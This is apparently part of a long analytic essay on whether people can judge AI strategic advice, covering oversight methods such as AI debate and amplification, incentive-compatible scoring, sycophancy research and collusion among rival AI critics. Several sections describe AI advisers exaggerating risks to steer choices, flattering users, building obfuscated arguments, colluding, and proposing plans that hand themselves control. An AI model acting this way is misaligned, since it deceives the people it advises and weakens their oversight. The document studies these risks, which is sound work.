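### Whether deliberation can keep up

AI could help people deliberate faster, but the steps people do themselves limit the gain. Suppose that half of the 2.5 years goes into gathering and analysing evidence, and the other half into ministers reading, the public commenting and parliament debating. If AI did the first half 100 times faster, that work would take less than five days instead of 15 months. The human half would still take 15 months, and the government has only three. Even instant analysis would only halve the total time, so people would have to cut their own part by about four-fifths to meet the deadline.

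MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to slow decisions. In 2020, for example, an American advisory committee met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The law requires at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which may explain part of the delay. Governments could change rules like this in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend building AI tools for advice and negotiation before the acceleration begins. It is harder to shorten the time legislators need to understand a proposal and persuade one another.

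Whether Drexler's quick gut choice from a menu is good enough depends on what people would have done with more time. A better adviser can quickly list options that people would need days to think of. But Kennedy's advisers had the option of a naval blockade on the first day, when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised it. Most of the group favoured air strikes then, and they needed the following days to argue about the risks and change their minds. A good menu would not have replaced that argument, though an adviser who clearly explained the dangers of an air strike might have shortened it.

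People can also agree to slow some decisions down. The five-second pause worked in 2010 because the exchange stopped everyone trading the contract at the same moment, so waiting put no trader at a disadvantage. A parliament can similarly require everyone in its country to wait a year before building a certain kind of weapon. Rival governments would need an agreement that each side could verify, much as they do for nuclear arms control. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some agreements, such as those to share power once AI has overtaken people, will be feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration starts.

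### Fast tactics and slow strategy in cyber conflict

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) finds that cyber conflict is fast in its tactics but not in its strategy, even though the weapons and their immediate targets are software. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, judged how more capable AI would affect each of 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict that other scholars had collected. He had no experiments to draw on for most of the claims, and he describes his assessments as preliminary and uncertain.

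At the tactical level, programs can already scan a network or download malicious code so quickly that AI has little left to speed up. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and attackers sometimes have to go slowly to avoid detection. Lohn expects AI to make more difference to tactical jobs that take people a long time, such as finding or repairing a flaw in a program.

Operations and strategy are slower because people and bureaucracies have to settle many questions before they act. An intelligence agency might be able to shut down a foreign power station in seconds, but another agency may be using the same access to spy, the foreign ministry may worry about allies, and lawyers may ask which hospitals would lose electricity. Lohn thinks such delays will continue as long as people want control over the agents acting for them, whether human or machine.

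He adds that even handing the whole decision to superhuman machines might not remove the delays. The people affected want different things and often haven't said what they want. A machine that took their preferences into account would have to learn what they were, and faster processing alone would not reveal the foreign ministry's view of an attack.

Lohn's analysis supports Drexler's claim that strategy is slower than tactics. Drexler argues that strategic choices are seldom urgent, while Lohn argues that consulting people takes time, which a government can save by not consulting them. He concludes that the pace of operations and strategy depends mostly on how brazen people are and how willing they are to delegate. A government that ignored its allies and its own lawyers could order the attack on the power station within the hour, with or without AI. A rival that feared such an attack might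 feel it had to decide just as fast.

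## Whether people can judge strategic advice

Even ministers who have months to choose a defence policy may choose badly if they can't tell good advice from bad (low evaluability). Under Drexler's third premise, their adviser can suggest excellent options, but the ministers still have to pick one.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so people don't need to be able to find strategic options themselves to judge them. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute, and a manager who can't program can try out a booking system. But checking a ten-year defence policy may take almost as much skill as writing one.

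### Why strategic advice is hard to check

The water company's director can test her AI adviser's pump settings by using them on some days and not on others, then comparing the pressure readings at the end of the month. She can't test the adviser's plan to flood the valley for a reservoir in the same way, because the results will take decades.

People who judge strategic advice have too few cases to learn from. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two options 60 per cent of the time, and they want to be fairly sure that this isn't luck. Guessing would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points over n decisions. Over 100 decisions, the standard deviation is 5 points, so a record of 60 per cent is two standard deviations better than guessing, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A system that runs water pumps can make 100 decisions in a morning, but a government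 that faces 40 major decisions a century would take 250 years to make that many.

Even then, someone would have to know which option had been better, and nobody sees what the rejected option would have done. If the director builds the reservoir and the taps never run dry, she still won't know whether repairing the leaks would have worked just as well for half the money. She can't compare the two plans by alternating between them, as she could with two pump settings.

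People may also disagree about what counts as success. A reservoir might save a city from drought but flood the villages in the valley. A villager and a city councillor could agree on every fact about the reservoir and still disagree about whether the adviser who recommended it had done well.

The director can get some early evidence by scoring the parts of the plan she can check soon, such as the forecast of next year's rainfall or the cost of the first mile of new pipe. This would expose a careless adviser. But a system that predicts next year's rainfall well may still be wrong about the city's population in thirty years, and the choice of plan may depend mostly on that population.

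### Christiano's dilemma

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the problem this creates in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that no person can follow. People can approve the design and see whether its consequences are good, or they can refuse it because they don't understand it. If they always refuse in such cases, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

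Christiano was mainly concerned with how to train such systems. Developers could reward a system for a simple result, such as a company's profit, regardless of how it reached its decisions. He thought this raised serious safety concerns, and preferred to reward a decision because people understood why it was good. The drawback, as the accelerator shows, is that people can then reward only the designs they understand.

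Waiting to see the consequences is a worse option for strategic advice than for the accelerator. Physicists would find out whether the accelerator worked soon after switching it on and could then change the design, but the director would have no second chance once the valley had flooded.

Offering a menu of plans doesn't remove the dilemma. If the director can't follow the reasoning behind one plan, she probably can't follow the reasoning behind three. But she may be able to roughly estimate how good each plan is, and whether that is enough depends on the other plans.

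### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose the adviser offers her two plans, which are really worth 10 and 8 in millions of pounds. She estimates the worth of each, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation σ of 2. She then takes the plan with the higher estimate. The true difference d between the plans is 2, and the error in her estimate of that difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, or about 2.83. She therefore picks the worse plan with probability

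Φ(−d / σ√2) = Φ(−0.71) ≈ 0.24

Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. She loses 2 if she chooses wrongly, so her expected loss is 0.24 × 2, or about 0.5.

Now suppose the second plan would lose 100, and both plans are so obscure that σ is also 100. She picks the bad plan about 22 per cent of the time, slightly less often than before, but a wrong choice now leaves her 110 worse off, so her expected loss is about 24.

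| True worth of the two plans | Error in each estimate (σ) | Chance of picking the worse plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 2 | 24% | 0.5 |
| 10 and 8 | 100 | 49% | 1.0 |
| 10 and −100 | 2 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 10 and −100 | 50 | 6% | 6.6 |
| 10 and −100 | 100 | 22% | 24 |

If both plans are good, the director loses little by being a poor judge. Even if she tossed a coin, she would lose only 1 on average. This supports Drexler, since a leader who can barely understand the options does well as long as they are all excellent. It also means her judgement adds almost nothing to the result, so the case for letting her choose rests on her right to decide what the city values.

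Poor judgement is dangerous when the menu includes a disaster that she can't recognise. If σ is 100 and she takes the plan that looks better from the menu with 10 and −100, she can expect to lose 14, so she would do better to reject both plans and get nothing. But she doesn't know which menu she has. If σ is 100 for both menus, she gains on average by accepting the adviser's menus as long as fewer than about 39 per cent of them contain the disaster. If the disaster were worth −1,000 and her errors were also ten times as large, the limit would fall to about 4 per cent.

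Drexler's third premise therefore depends on how reliably the adviser excludes disastrous plans from the menu. An adviser that can find excellent plans may still include disastrous ones, and the director can't establish its reliability by studying the plans, because she can't judge them. She has to rely on what she knows about the adviser, such as its record on easier questions and how its developers trained it. The calculation also leaves out any plans missing from the menu. If the adviser omitted a plan worth 30, she would lose at least 20 however well she judged the other two.

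### Experiments with right answers

Researchers have mostly studied how people use AI advice on questions with known answers, since they need to score the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

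On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When the people were better at the task than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One set of experiments used an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time on each of several tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the system's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI system.

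If this pattern holds for strategy, once AI systems become the better strategists, a leader with the final say will make some of their good decisions worse. She would still do better than a leader with no AI adviser. That may be the more relevant comparison for anyone who wants to keep the final say because the system's aims might differ from their own. The experiments could not measure how well keeping control protects against such a difference, because the researchers had fixed what counted as a good answer.

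Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, it made no significant difference whether the system explained its advice or stated how confident it was. This weakens the hope that a leader could judge a plan properly if the adviser explained it, though a strategic briefing is much more substantial than an explanation of why a review looks fake.

None of this tested strategic judgement. In about 85 per cent of the comparisons, people chose from options defined by the researchers, usually without lasting consequences. The AI systems were also much weaker than today's. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to people and others to the AI in advance, which is closer to what Drexler proposes. The average gain in those three was 0.22, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the arrangement could help a lot or do harm.

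### Business advice in Kenya

A field experiment in Kenya came closer to strategy. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave AI advice to small business owners and measured their sales and profits. The researchers explain in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that they recruited 640 owners in trades such as farming, food and car washing. From May to November 2023, a random half could ask business questions over WhatsApp of an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other half received an online training guide.

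On average, the AI adviser made no clear difference. But among owners whose businesses had been in the top half before the trial, those with the adviser did about 15 per cent better than those without it. In the bottom half, owners with the adviser did nearly 10 per cent worse. The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, says only that high performers "may have benefited".

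Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, which mixed generic tips with ideas suited to the business. The weaker owners were more likely to follow the generic tips. They cut their prices and spent more on advertising, which often cost them more than it brought in. The stronger owners picked out the ideas that suited their business. A cybercafe owner started renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

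This resembles the menu with a bad plan on it. The adviser offered some good ideas and some harmful ones, so whether the advice helped depended on the owner's ability to tell them apart. If every suggestion had suited the business, the weaker owners could have followed any of them safely. More capable advisers might leave out the harmful tips, but GPT-4 included them even though it was a leading model at the time.

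The explanation for the difference in results is less certain than the difference itself. In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, that the weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. They compared averages over hundreds of businesses, so some weak owners could have gained from the advice and some strong ones could have lost.

This is the only study described here that tested decisions resembling strategic ones. The owners had to decide which problems to work on, with their own money at stake and no correct answer. But most of their choices were small and easy to reverse, and the results came within months. The trial also shows how hard it is to tell what a rejected option would have achieved, since no owner could know what she would have earned without the adviser. The researchers could estimate this because about 320 other owners had no adviser,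 but a government choosing a nuclear policy has no such comparison group.

### When there is too much to check

People may also stop checking advice even when they are able to. Over-reliance means following a system's suggestions without looking for further information, and it becomes more tempting when the system produces more than anyone has time to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer added to its software. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90 per cent of proposed changes to AI. Developers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

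The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month, as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

This may have been a sensible use of the reviewers' time. He and colleagues found that the share of changes reversing earlier ones did not rise, and that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they warn that these measures miss many defects and provide little evidence of whether the code will be easy to maintain. The hotel booking system that assumed a single currency, for example, would have passed both measures for its first year.

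*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend in code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how people treat its work. The decline was clearer among contributors who appeared to run fleets of coding agents. People reviewed about half of those contributors' changes in early 2024, but the rate later fell below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in the repositories that the researchers could follow throughout.

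Neither study tested strategic judgement, since the reviewers were approving individual pieces of code. A board of directors, by contrast, may see only a few strategic proposals a year and still lack the time to study one properly. If the board approves a bad proposal unread, there may be no equivalent of a failed software test to reveal the mistake within days.

### Persuasion by the adviser

The menu calculation assumed that the director's errors were random. An adviser that argued for a plan could bias her errors in that plan's favour. If its arguments raised her estimate of the disastrous plan's value by 50, she would choose that plan about 34 per cent of the time instead of 22, and her expected loss would rise from 24 to 37.

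Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI systems can persuade people. In their first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them to prepare. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

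The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their views.

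Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. This casts more doubt on people's ability to judge advice than the debaters' defeat does. The people in these conversations couldn't tell true claims from false ones, and directors who receive 200 pages in an afternoon would have little more chance to do so.

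The AI's effect mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That matters a great deal for an election campaign that starts a year early. It would reassure a board less, because the adviser has to persuade the directors only until they sign.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test strategic choices. Participants gave their opinions on public policy, which had no consequences for them. In a separate experiment with real money, people gave an average of 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI system than after an unrelated chat, compared with 6.6 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers. But a director has more at stake, more time and colleagues to consult. The AI systems were also following instructions to persuade, so the results show what an adviser could do. An adviser trained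 not to steer people might behave differently. Also, no one in these conversations argued the other side.

### Using AI to check AI

People who can't judge a machine's advice unaided could ask other machines to help them. Researchers call the general problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisors "scalable oversight". The simplest method is critique, in which a second system looks for faults in the first one's proposal. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano described a more elaborate method, AI debate, as a possible way out of his dilemma:

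1. One system proposes an action and gives its reasons.
2. A second system attacks whichever part of the case it thinks is weakest.
3. The first system replies, the second answers the reply, and the dispute narrows.
4. A person decides who has won.

The judge has to follow only one line of argument through the case. If the critic can choose among ten points of attack at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible lines. The critic is free to pick the one most damaging to the proposal, so if the critic still loses, the judge has some reason to think the other lines would have failed too.

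Suppose the water company's adviser recommends the reservoir. A critic objects that the plan assumes a drought as severe as any in the last 200 years. The adviser replies that the climate is getting drier, and the critic answers that the adviser's rainfall figures come from a gauge that engineers moved to a drier hillside in 1990. The director can find out whether the gauge moved, even though she can't assess a climate model.

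Christiano also described iterated amplification, in which a person, assisted by several copies of the current AI, supervises the training of a slightly more capable system. Copies of the improved system then assist in the next round, so the supervising team should stay more capable than the system it trains. He acknowledged that by the end the person's role becomes "kind of minimal". A leader who judged strategy this way might have excellent help and keep the formal right to decide, while the assistants gained much of the real authority.

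His main doubt about debate was whether it favours the truth, even with an unbiased judge. One side may win because its answer is easier to defend. He asked his listeners to imagine a clever person who knows no calculus judging two quantum physicists who disagree about a particle accelerator. He could imagine it working, but found the prospect intimidating. People can often learn from a debate between experts who know a little more than they do, he said, but society doesn't have a good record of bridging very large gaps in expertise.

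A related weakness is the "obfuscated argument", in which a dishonest system splits a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, so that its opponent can detect that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on the rules of such debates, reports that a newer format, prover-estimator debate, has made progress on this problem. One system breaks the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the opponent doesn't have to find the exact mistake.

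### How far this help reaches

Recent experiments give some support to debate with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions more accurately after an AI debate than before it. The judges didn't already know the answers, so the improvement came from the debate. Judges who were highly confident afterwards were also more likely to be right, which would help a leader decide when to trust her own verdict.

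When weaker AI models judged the debates, accuracy improved significantly in some cases and fell in others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, so the benefit may depend on the models and the tasks. An organisation that wants AI systems to judge most of the debates, as the software company let them review most of the code, can't yet assume that the debates will lead to better answers. Human judges have weaknesses too, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether rhetorical tricks exploit them on questions with known answers.

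Imperfect AI help can still be valuable. When the disastrous plan is among the options, halving the director's error from 100 to 50 cuts her expected loss from 24 to 6.6. In theory, she could halve her error by averaging four assessments as accurate as her own, as long as their errors were independent. But if four AI critics learned from the same text and all underestimate how long droughts can last, averaging their assessments helps much less. A critic from a different developer, or an engineer who has seen the valley, might then help more than three further copies of the same model.

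Experimenters can show that debate improves accuracy only where they know the right answer. Some parts of a strategic decision are matters of fact, such as whether the estimate for the dam includes the cost of moving a road. On these, a critic can help the director just as it helps judges in an experiment. Other parts are forecasts. No debater knows how many people will live in the city in thirty years, but a critic can point out that the adviser extrapolated from two unusual years. Researchers could test how well this works by staging debates about events a few months away and waiting for the outcomes, though success on those forecasts might not mean success on thirty-year ones.

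The remaining question is how much the villages matter compared with the risk that the city runs dry. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* says people have to verify AI output partly because many tasks are subjective or fuzzy. A debate can bring up things the director hadn't considered, such as the graves in the valley or the hospitals that would lose water. If she changes her mind after hearing both sides, she may have understood the choice better or given in to the more skilful debater, and researchers have no correct answer to help them tell which.

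## How advice can be built so that it does not steer the choice

A director would want to know that her AI adviser was not built to change her mind. Drexler discusses this problem in section 25 of his 2019 report, which covers "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. He responds to the suggestion that oracles are safer than agents by arguing that the difference can blur, because an oracle also affects the world through the people who follow its advice. Whether an oracle has any incentive to manipulate those people depends on what its developers reward.

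### Rewarding results or rewarding forecasts

Suppose the developers of the water company's adviser reward it for results, which they measure by how much water the city ends up with. Let m be the adviser's message, a the plan the director chooses and V the result. The adviser does best by sending the message that maximises

Σ P(a | m) E[V | a]

The sum runs over all the plans, where P(a | m) is the chance that she chooses plan a after reading message m, and E[V | a] is the average result if she does. Once the plans are fixed, the message can change only P(a | m), so training rewards whatever wording moves her towards the plan with the highest E[V | a].

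Suppose the adviser's reward is the developers' score for the chosen plan, which is 10 for the reservoir and 6 for leak repairs. The score does not count effects on the villages in the valley. The true chance of a serious water shortage under the repair plan is 10 per cent. If the adviser reports that figure, the director chooses the reservoir with probability 0.3, and the adviser's expected reward is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2. If it exaggerates the risk to 40 per cent, she chooses the reservoir with probability 0.9, and its expected reward rises to 9.6.

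Drexler's alternative is to reward advice for the results it would produce if the client accepted it. A planning system would then look for the version of each plan with the highest E[V | a], and P(a | m) would no longer matter. Developers can treat forecasts the same way. Let q be the reported chance of a shortage under the repair plan, and let X be 1 if a shortage happens and 0 if it doesn't. The adviser's expected penalty is

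E[(q − X)² | repairs]

An honest report of 10 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for a report of 40 per cent. The adviser therefore minimises its expected penalty by reporting honestly, whichever plan the director is likely to choose. As Drexler puts it, the expected value of an outcome given an action does not depend on how probable the action is.

### Only one plan produces a result

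Developers can apply that penalty only if someone repairs the leaks, because nobody sees the results of a rejected plan. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that this is why the usual rules for rewarding honest forecasts don't work when a forecast helps to choose the action.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A client wants whichever of two projects is more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50 per cent chance and project B has 25 per cent. The adviser's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, so scores closer to zero are better. If it reports honestly, the client picks A and the adviser expects ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance, the client picks B, and the adviser expects

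0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The adviser gains by understating the better project's prospects, because B's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a client with one adviser always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this problem.

The client could choose partly by lottery instead. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a rule that divides the adviser's score by the probability of the action taken. If the client picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, a score on B is multiplied by ten, which makes up for how rarely the client picks it. The adviser then can't gain by making either project more likely. But every action needs some chance of being chosen, so the director would occasionally have to flood a valley because of the lottery.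 Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking an action at random if it is bad enough.

Hudson's solution uses two advisers and scores each on its accuracy minus the other's. For each project, the client uses the more favourable forecast. Suppose both advisers claim that A has a 20 per cent chance, so the client picks B and both score zero. If one of them switches to the honest figure of 50 per cent, the client picks A and that adviser can expect to beat the other by 0.22, so neither has a reason to keep lying. Steering the client towards an easily predicted project doesn't improve either one's score, because it raises both advisers' accuracy by the same amount.

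Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and advisers alike, only zero-sum ones can work, and concludes that honest incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident. Drexler is therefore right about the objective he describes, but developers can't achieve it by scoring an adviser on what happens next alone. The evidence for Hudson's solution is still thin. The proofs assume that both advisers know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. There, models trained without the competition got better at predicting the chosen actions and worse at predicting the rest, and their users' gains levelled off early.

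An adviser trained on past decisions can't influence them, because they have already been made. For strategic advice, developers would probably have to train on past decisions anyway, since they can't wait thirty years to score a forecast. Hudson warns, though, that a model trained this way might start to influence choices once it is in use and able to do so.

An adviser may also have an interest in the decision apart from its score. A dam builder that supplied the water company's adviser would have such an interest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who would benefit from a particular decision, and proposes scoring rules that still give them an incentive to report honestly.

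### Forecasts that change the result

Asking for a separate forecast for each plan doesn't prevent a forecast from affecting how people carry the plan out. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant she would enjoy most but doesn't say what she would order. The adviser predicts that she won't enjoy one of them, so she orders something cheap there and doesn't enjoy it. Similarly, if the adviser predicts poor results from leak repairs, the director may approve a smaller budget, which leads to the poor results.

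The remedy is to describe each option in more detail, including the budget. This can produce an enormous number of options, but Hudson shows that a client can search them by repeatedly asking which half contains the best one. Ten questions are enough for 1,024 options. Detailed options still don't help when other people react to the forecast. If the city publishes a warning of water shortages, residents may use less water and prevent the shortages.

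### Building the menu

An adviser that forecasts honestly still has to decide what to show the director. Drexler wants it to keep every option that passes the Pareto test and to state the costs, benefits and risks separately. Suppose the director has four plans and cares about cost and the chance of a serious shortage over thirty years.

| Plan | Cost (£ million) | Chance of a shortage | On the menu? |
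|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 90 | 2% | Yes |
| Leak repairs | 60 | 5% | Yes |
| Water meters in every home | 20 | 12% | Yes |
| Desalination plant | 110 | 3% | No: the reservoir is cheaper and safer |

To rank the other three, someone has to decide how much the city would pay to make a shortage less likely. If it would pay less than about £5.7 million to reduce the chance by one percentage point, the meters are best. Between £5.7 million and £10 million, leak repairs are best, and above £10 million the reservoir is. An adviser that combined cost and risk into one score would have to assume a figure, and the director might never notice that the ranking depended on it.

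The menu also depends on which criteria people choose. If the director adds the number of homes flooded, the desalination plant returns to the menu, because it floods no homes, while the reservoir floods a valley. Each added criterion lets more plans through. If 1,000 plans had random, unrelated scores, on average about 7 would pass the Pareto test with two criteria, 29 with three and 157 with five.

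Nobody can study 157 plans, so someone has to shorten the list. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler suggests that AI systems could ask people what they want and use models of human disapproval to drop plans with terrible side effects. But the adviser's predictions about the director would then strongly influence which plans she sees. She could instead set the selection rule herself, for example by asking for the cheapest plan, the safest plan and three spaced evenly between them. A second adviser could then search the discarded plans for one she might prefer.

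Even a menu prepared honestly may contain plans that meet the criteria in a way nobody wanted, such as preventing shortages by driving factories out of the city. Drexler acknowledges that removing the incentive to manipulate doesn't solve this problem. People still have to rely on the options being good and on the adviser assessing them well.

### When the best plan is to put the adviser in charge

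In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a system that only makes plans may still end up in control. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the system itself, which may be more capable than anyone else available. For almost any goal, the best plan could therefore be to turn the system into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. It might happen as a side effect, or the plan might lead people to consult the system constantly and always follow its advice.

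This is a problem for Drexler's menu even if the adviser never manipulates anyone. Suppose a fifth plan lets the AI system run the whole water network for thirty years, costs £50 million and has a 2 per cent chance of a shortage. It is cheaper than the reservoir and just as safe, and it is both cheaper and safer than leak repairs. The Pareto test would remove both of those plans, leaving the director to choose between the meters and the AI system. To keep the reservoir and leak repairs on the menu, she would have to add human control as a criterion.

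Readers of Armstrong's post objected that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop has no reason to create an agent. One pointed out that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that even if a system suggests a plan and then stops, the plan may still turn the system into an agent. He accepted that the main question was how far his simple example applies to actual systems.

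Drexler's proposal that people give AI systems bounded tasks is a partial answer. A director who asks for a reservoir design is unlikely to get a proposal to hand over the network. But strategic questions are broad, and "how should the city get its water?" leaves room for such a proposal. She can refuse it if the adviser describes it openly, but she is less likely to notice that a plan is full of valves and contracts that only this adviser could manage.

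### Training on approval

Drexler's design assumes that developers reward accurate advice, but developers of language models often also reward answers that people like. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers train the main model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Many researchers suspect that this training causes sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

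Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when it would. In their idealised account, training changes the probability of each answer y from π₀(y) to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(βr(y))

where r(y) is the predicted approval and β is how strongly the developers train for it. Suppose the director wrongly believes that leak repairs never work, and the untrained adviser would agree with her 40 per cent of the time. If agreeing raises βr by 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and the adviser now agrees 64 per cent of the time. If correcting her raises βr by 1 instead, agreement falls to about 20 per cent.

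Shapira and colleagues tested whether human approval favours flattery or correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available models of human approval. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers selected replies more strictly for approval, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Approval training therefore doesn't always favour flattery, but it does so often enough to matter to a director who can't tell which questions are affected.

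They also propose subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a false belief. They have not tested the penalty in practice, and it requires developers to know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for trivia but much harder for a claim about the city's water needs in thirty years.

Approval training may not be the only cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of fairly small models at different stages of training. Even the models that had only learned to predict text shifted towards an answer when the question said that someone had claimed it was right, and they gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable person's. But those models largely kept their answers when a user objected, while every version with later training changed its answers more often. If the objection named another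 answer, most of the later versions abandoned answers they had strongly favoured about as often as ones they had barely favoured. The director should therefore ask her question before giving her own opinion, and if the adviser changes its answer to match hers, she should treat that as only weak evidence that she is right.

The adviser in the earlier example exaggerated the shortage, which pushed the director towards the plan that earned the adviser the most reward. A sycophantic adviser instead pushes her further towards the plan she already favours. She keeps control of the choice but loses the independent assessment that was supposed to improve it.

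### When appealing advice sells

Drexler admits that competition may undo his design. If developers measure success by demand for their systems' advice, he writes, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, much as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He expects competition to favour systems that strongly manipulate people unless something counteracts it.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that the changes together weakened its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but good ratings from users in trials persuaded the company to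 release it. OpenAI then withdrew the update and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Competition for users may push companies towards such ratings, although here users' complaints also led the company to reverse course. A client would find it harder to notice flattery about a thirty-year plan.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even when the models were told to stay truthful. The models were promoting products and candidates rather than advising clients, but training an adviser to win subscriptions would create a similar incentive.

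### Several advisers

Drexler's main safeguard against a misleading adviser is to have rival systems propose and criticise plans. Advanced systems might collude to deceive people, but Drexler argues in section 20 of his report that people can easily prevent this. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly, see what the others do and can succeed even if some refuse to join in. Developers can create the opposite conditions by using many systems with different training and opposing tasks, giving each one only the information it needs, and letting none keep any memory between questions. A single critic that reports a flaw can then defeat the deception.

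Suppose a plan has a hidden flaw and each of five critics has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, at least one critic finds it about 97 per cent of the time. But if they all have the same blind spot, which can happen without collusion, the chance stays at 50 per cent, the same as with one critic.

Evidence suggests that language models share many blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026)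 found hints of the same pattern among confident errors by OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the result was based on only 12 shared errors and wasn't statistically significant.

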